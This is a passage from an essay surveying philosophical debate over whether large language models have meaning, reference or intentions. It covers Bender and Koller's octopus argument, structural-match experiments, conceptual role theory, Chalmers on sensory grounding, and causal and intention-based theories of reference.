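Søgaard's own experiment with pictures did use pairs. He fitted a linear mapping between an image model and BERT on some matched images and words, then tested it on others. In 68% of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. Ramidi and Scharp play down the pairs as minimal reference points, but Bender and Koller's case allows none. The image model had also learned from pictures that people had sorted into named categories, and Pavlick counts such training as indirect contact with language.

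Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to text without using any known pairs. For each category, they averaged an image model's vectors for the pictures and a language model's vectors for the descriptions. They then hid which averages belonged together and looked for the assignment that made the distances between the image averages best agree with the distances between the text averages. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million assignments, few enough to check them all, and the best one was sometimes entirely correct. Commercial software already fails on problems with fewer than 30 categories, so Schnaus and colleagues wrote a faster method that finds good approximate answers. According to Ramidi and Scharp, a classifier built this way correctly named 51.1% of the pictures in a standard collection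 with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%.

So the match that Bender and Koller thought it absurd to expect does exist, at least in part, and a computer can find it. But the computer had some help, because the matching tests used averages by category. Someone had already sorted the pictures and texts, which is a good part of what a learner would have to do. Success also varied greatly with the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to pick sets that were likely to work. They also found that shuffling the correct assignment lowers the agreement even between untrained networks, so some of the shared structure may come from the raw pictures and texts rather than from anything the models learned.

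Naming ten kinds of object is also far from enough to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", which requires understanding a verb and counting. More words might help, though. Ramidi and Scharp cite Roads and Love, who found that the signal of a correct match grows stronger as the number of concepts increases.

They also suggest that an octopus with a camera could learn what "coconut" refers to, without having seen one, by trying out mappings from its pictures to the islanders' words. That is more than the experiments support. O's camera would record fish and seaweed, while A and B write about palm trees and ropes, so the patterns in its pictures and in their words may not have the same shape.

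### When is a match about anything?

Even a perfect structural match might be no more than a resemblance. Ramidi and Scharp note that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese occupy nearly the same place among their neighbours, though there are no dragons for either to match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of a pattern in a frog's brain that could by chance mirror the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Nobody would say that the frog was representing asteroids. Williams argues that a structural match can make an internal state about something only if the system uses the match and the system's success depends on how close the match is.

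The colour study does not meet that standard. Williams describes the match that Abdou and colleagues found as modest but statistically significant, and offers a rival explanation. A model might track only which words appear with "turquoise" and "navy". Because those patterns of word use mirror the colours, the model's states would too, as a side effect.

On this account, what counts as success depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by naming Warsaw as the capital, since people would go on writing that. For a model also trained on human judgements of honesty and helpfulness, "Warsaw" would be a mistake. Training on such judgements further rewards a model for keeping track of the world, but it also takes the model outside Bender and Koller's thesis.

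Williams thinks a pure text predictor could still represent the world, because a record of the true capitals may help it predict what people write. To test this, researchers could push a model's internal states closer to the real arrangement of countries and capitals, then closer to the arrangement of the words, and see which change improves its predictions more. The test works only where the two arrangements differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

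Existing experiments offer partial evidence on this question. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding the same vector to a model's activity could turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", so relations among internal states can affect what a model writes, but the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. When Chen and colleagues pushed two models' states for a city away from its true position on the map, the models got worse at naming its country. Williams objects that they judged text predictors by whether their answers were true rather than probable, and that they did not test the rival arrangement of words.

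If a model relied on one internal record of each fact, its answer should not depend on the wording of the question. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They had the model paraphrase or translate a question, gave it both versions, and checked whether the answers agreed. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, the answers to the original and the paraphrase agreed in 61.5% of cases, compared with 88.9% when the model got the same wording twice. Asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli for one wording and Karin Dedler for the other. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, translation into German lowered agreement to 51.2%, and poor translations explained little of the drop.

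OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times since, so these figures can't be applied to current models. They still count against the view that fluent answers in 2023 came from a firm grasp of meaning, especially since human ratings had helped to train GPT-3.5. But they do not show that the model had learned only form. Ohmer and colleagues also found that it generally did better on facts about a country's writers and companies when they asked in that country's language. For Dutch writers, its score in Dutch was almost four percentage points above its average. Someone who had studied Dutch novels at school in Amsterdam might also recall them better in Dutch, but this would not mean that they didn't understand the English questions.

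## Does meaning require reference, senses or intentions?

Experiments can show how much of the structure of colours or photographs a model recovers from text, but not whether that structure is meaning, because that depends on what meaning is. Some philosophers who resist Bender and Koller's conclusion deny that a word needs to refer to anything to have meaning. Others accept that words refer, but deny that reference requires senses, or intentions in whoever produces the words.

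### Postage stamps and forces

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, conclude that reference cannot determine the concept of a postage stamp, since nobody who knows the phrase has considered everything it could apply to. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but some real stamps are just barcodes, and a country could make stamps of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very big parcels. What these stamps share is roughly that people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. For example, when credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

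Piantadosi and Hill borrow another example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = ma, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. It relates the three quantities without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it could not say what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it still have meaning. Some expressions, such as "the king of San Francisco", refer to nothing, but people can still reason that if the city had a king, he would live in the Presidio, a grand park by the bay.

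These examples show that many words mean something without a known referent, but not that a whole language could do without reference. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it could. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which, like colour, matters for some words and not for others. The octopus's concept of a coconut would lack the part about how coconuts look, but it could have other parts. Similarly, people had a concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition.

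Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because conceptual roles produced the text. Similarly, someone can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity causes that movement. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of only one. Text might be a similarly limited record of thought. The comparison shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover, but it doesn't show how much a language model does recover. Piantadosi and Hill call that an empirical question, and their answer is a promising but partial yes.

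They also object that Bender and Koller assume, rather than show, that reference is the key to meaning. This is only partly fair. Bender and Koller's examples, such as the coconut that O cannot pick out, do depend heavily on reference. But their definition requires only a link to something outside language, and it allows for intents about invented situations, so it can handle the king of San Francisco. Conceptual roles are also outside language, because they belong to people's thoughts. A better objection is that if a learner can work out these roles from text, form carries more information about what is outside language than Bender and Koller allow.

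However, a pattern of relations may fit more than one subject. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use the example of "and", which should suit conceptual role theory because it refers to nothing. Anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer A and may infer B, and anyone who accepts both A and B may infer "A and B". An electrical circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high follows the same pattern, but it may have nothing to do with "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already express something true or false.

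The objection holds for a single word but is weaker against a whole vocabulary, because few other sets of things are related in all the ways that letters, stamps, payments and post offices are. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, therefore requires that a model of the world cover a sizeable part of everyday concepts and relate them in ways that people can recognise. A water clock does not meet this requirement, even though its water level tracks the time.

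### Thinking without senses

Another common complaint about text-only models is that they have never seen or touched anything. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Chalmers (2024) states this complaint as an argument with two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. The conclusion is that language models lack genuine thought.

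Chalmers mainly attacks the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images either. It might start by judging that one plus one is two, then go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be if we discovered that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. He thinks this is plausible for the concept of red, but not for the concept of two. Aquinas wrote that the intellect contains nothing that was not first in the senses, but even he believed that angels think without them.

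A language model takes in and produces text, so Chalmers compares it with a "pure thinker/talker", which can also understand and use language. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", this being could come to think about Obama, much as people can think about strangers they read about in the newspaper. But it could not fully grasp red, like Mary, the character in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers accepts similar limits for concepts of bodily action, such as dancing, and arguably for concepts of space.

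This answers the argument from the senses fairly well, but it does less to answer Bender and Koller. Chalmers stipulates that the thinker/talker understands language, then asks what it could learn by using language. O has to reach that understanding from telegraph signals, and Bender and Koller argue that he can't. They don't require senses either, since they allow that a system might learn from records of conversations marked to show whether communication succeeded. Chalmers does not argue that language models think, and he says that arguments from their lack of communicative intent need separate treatment.

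In March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on the same question, titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that they do, along with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning of New York University. Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan took the other side. In his address, Chalmers cited OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 versions with and without images on law school exams and similar exams. The two versions' scores were usually the same or very close. But the text-only version was trained on many descriptions of what people see, so its training still depended on people's senses.

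### Words with a history

Bender and Koller describe what passes along the cable as form, but A and B meant something by every message. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen base a reply on this fact, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell that reply with an example. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so what she says is false, but it is still about Peano. The name refers to him because the people she got it from use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's inputs are likewise "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

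The idea comes from causal theories of reference, especially that of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Parents name a baby and mention the name to friends, and it passes from person to person in a chain that leads back to the child. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, so the pet's name does not refer to the emperor.

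A machine without intentions seems unable to meet that condition. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no intentions but argues that they can refer without them. According to Koch, the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and training does this for a model because developers build it to use words as they are used in its training text. Koch also thinks that the octopus test sets the wrong standard for reference. In one example, Martha has been away from the world for years and hears of Barack Obama only from a conspiracy theorist, who says that he was not born in the United States. She knows nothing true about Obama and could not pick him out, but if she asks whether he is still alive, her question is about him.

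Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts Koch's conclusion but not the argument for it. Green doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A text might record someone pointing out a red beach ball, which a model without sight cannot do. Koch's account also suits names and words for kinds of things better than words such as "all" or "not".

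Green relies instead on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka", aware only that it is a noun followed by a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it may be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words, because grammar played no part in producing it. Language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their usual meanings. A model's lack of communicative intent does not imply that its output means nothing in English.

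Green deliberately sets a low standard, and O meets it easily. Bender and Koller can accept this, because in their own story A reads O's messages using the standing meanings of English words. The speaker in the Swahili example, much like O, produces a meaningful sentence without knowing what it means. A word's origin can therefore explain why a model's output is about Peano or coconuts, but it does not show that the model understands the word, and Koch and Green do not say that it does.

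Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024. By Søgaard's account, they doubt that a word's outside history can explain reference in general, though they seem to accept it for some parts of speech. They conclude that models have the kind of meaning that comes from relations among words, but not reference. Søgaard also worries that, if history alone is what matters, a model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would have the same causal link to its training text as a fluent one. This is a serious objection to the view that such a link is enough for understanding.

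### What would ground a model's own states

Even if the word "coconut" refers to coconuts whenever a model prints it, the numbers inside the model might be only about text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) treat this as a new version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They ask what could connect a vector, the list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text, to things in the world. They leave aside whether the model understands anything.

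In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a model's internal state to refer to a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped the model succeed. Text can satisfy the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. Most people likewise know of quarks and ancient cities only from others. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If developers reward true answers, training keeps states partly because they track how things are.

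They suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board position, since this helps it predict the next move. Adding a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee that a model's words are grounded, because the model might learn only patterns among pixels from the images. This is a problem for Bender and Koller's critics as well as their supporters, since giving O a camera would not by itself ground his words.

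Søgaard objects to the appeal to fine-tuning by imagining a model so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves its parameters unchanged. If only fine-tuned models refer, the fine-tuned version refers and the identical original doesn't, which Søgaard finds absurd. But philosophers who explain reference by history already accept that exact duplicates can differ in what they refer to. Chalmers describes two identical thinker/talkers on different planets, whose word "water" refers to whatever liquid the people around them call by that name. The harder question for Coelho Mollo and Millière is why fine-tuning should count as selection if it leaves the model unchanged.

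### Can words mean something that nobody meant?

Koch and Green both hold that words can keep their meaning when the system that produces them intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, argue that an utterance has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have them.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita mistakes a sports bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which makes sense only if her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain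 but means footwear in Canada. They think only the speaker's intentions, which need not be conscious, can settle which conventions apply.

The bat example shows that intentions can decide between meanings that a word already has. The claim that the word has no meaning without intentions goes much further. Green allows that a model's "Aristotle" may be ambiguous between the philosopher and the shipping magnate, that the surrounding text often settles which one is meant, and that sometimes nothing does. The same happens when people don't notice that they are being ambiguous.

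Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models having intentions depends partly on how models process text. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word is used for an animal or a piece of equipment. At most, this is true of the initial vector, before the model processes the surrounding text. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models learn to represent words according to their contexts, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This removes one reason for saying that a model could not intend either meaning, though it does not prove that a model does.

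Piantadosi and Hill think that models have intentions of a sort. If intending something means that one's words come from an internal representation of their meaning, they say, then models qualify, because their essential function is to turn language into internal states and back. If it means planning what a sentence will achieve, they think large models probably do this implicitly, though less well than people. In 2022 they could cite work suggesting that models track the situation a text describes, but they had much less evidence that models plan what their sentences will achieve.

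In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald begin with the view that a model is like a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, because the model copies words from meaningful text and combines them in ways that depend on that text having been intelligible.

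A newly invented name has no meaning to inherit from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who built the model, rated its answers, wrote the prompt or read the reply, and they find problems with each. For instance, they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt.

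Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not share that intuition. They compare a model's output to a sentence-shaped trail that an ant has accidentally left in the sand. A reader can treat the trail as if someone had written it, and may learn something from it, but the trail means nothing. They would presumably say that readers recognise Robespierre from the description and supply the reference themselves, as A supplies the meaning of O's praise for her catapult.

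Lederman and Mahowald see interpretationism as a simple solution. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be accurate, apply to a wide range of situations and be easy to use. It doesn't help to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. It does help to say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, and this also predicts that she won't want more after several cups. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, there is already evidence that language models have intentions, whether or not they are conscious. Bender could not then dismiss test results as irrelevant to communicative intent, because a model's performance would bear directly on whether it means what it says. But many philosophers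 reject interpretationism, and the Marion Starlight example doesn't force them to accept it.

### Five positions and a missing one

Søgaard's survey sorts the debate by whether models have meaning that comes from relations among words, whether they also have reference, and where the reference comes from.

| What language models have | Who holds this, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| Patterns of form and no meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller |
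| Meaning from relations among words, without reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Both, with reference through a structural match | Pavlick; Søgaard in earlier work |
| Both, with reference through the community that uses the words | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Meaning from relations among words, with reference only in chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

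Søgaard defends a combined view, in which structural matches best explain colour words and a community's use best explains names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye later agreed with Bender and Koller that outputs have no meaning. Green is closest to those who appeal to the community. Chalmers fits none of these groups because he never says that actual models mean anything.

Some of these authors do not fit neatly into one position. Piantadosi and Hill do not rule out reference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that text prediction alone may sometimes provide it. Søgaard suspects that Bender and Koller, if pressed, would accept that models have the meaning that comes from relations among words, because models are too small to have memorised every inference they make. Bender and Koller already accept that BERT learned something that reflects meaning, so part of this disagreement is about what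 to call it.

The disagreement is partly about labels, but it also concerns speakers' intents, which are absent from all five positions. Søgaard defines understanding as grasping a text in its linguistic context, without the situation around it. By that standard, the husband who left without a coat understood "It's raining" as soon as he grasped that rain was falling, but Bender and Koller would say he had not yet understood his wife, because he had missed her intent.
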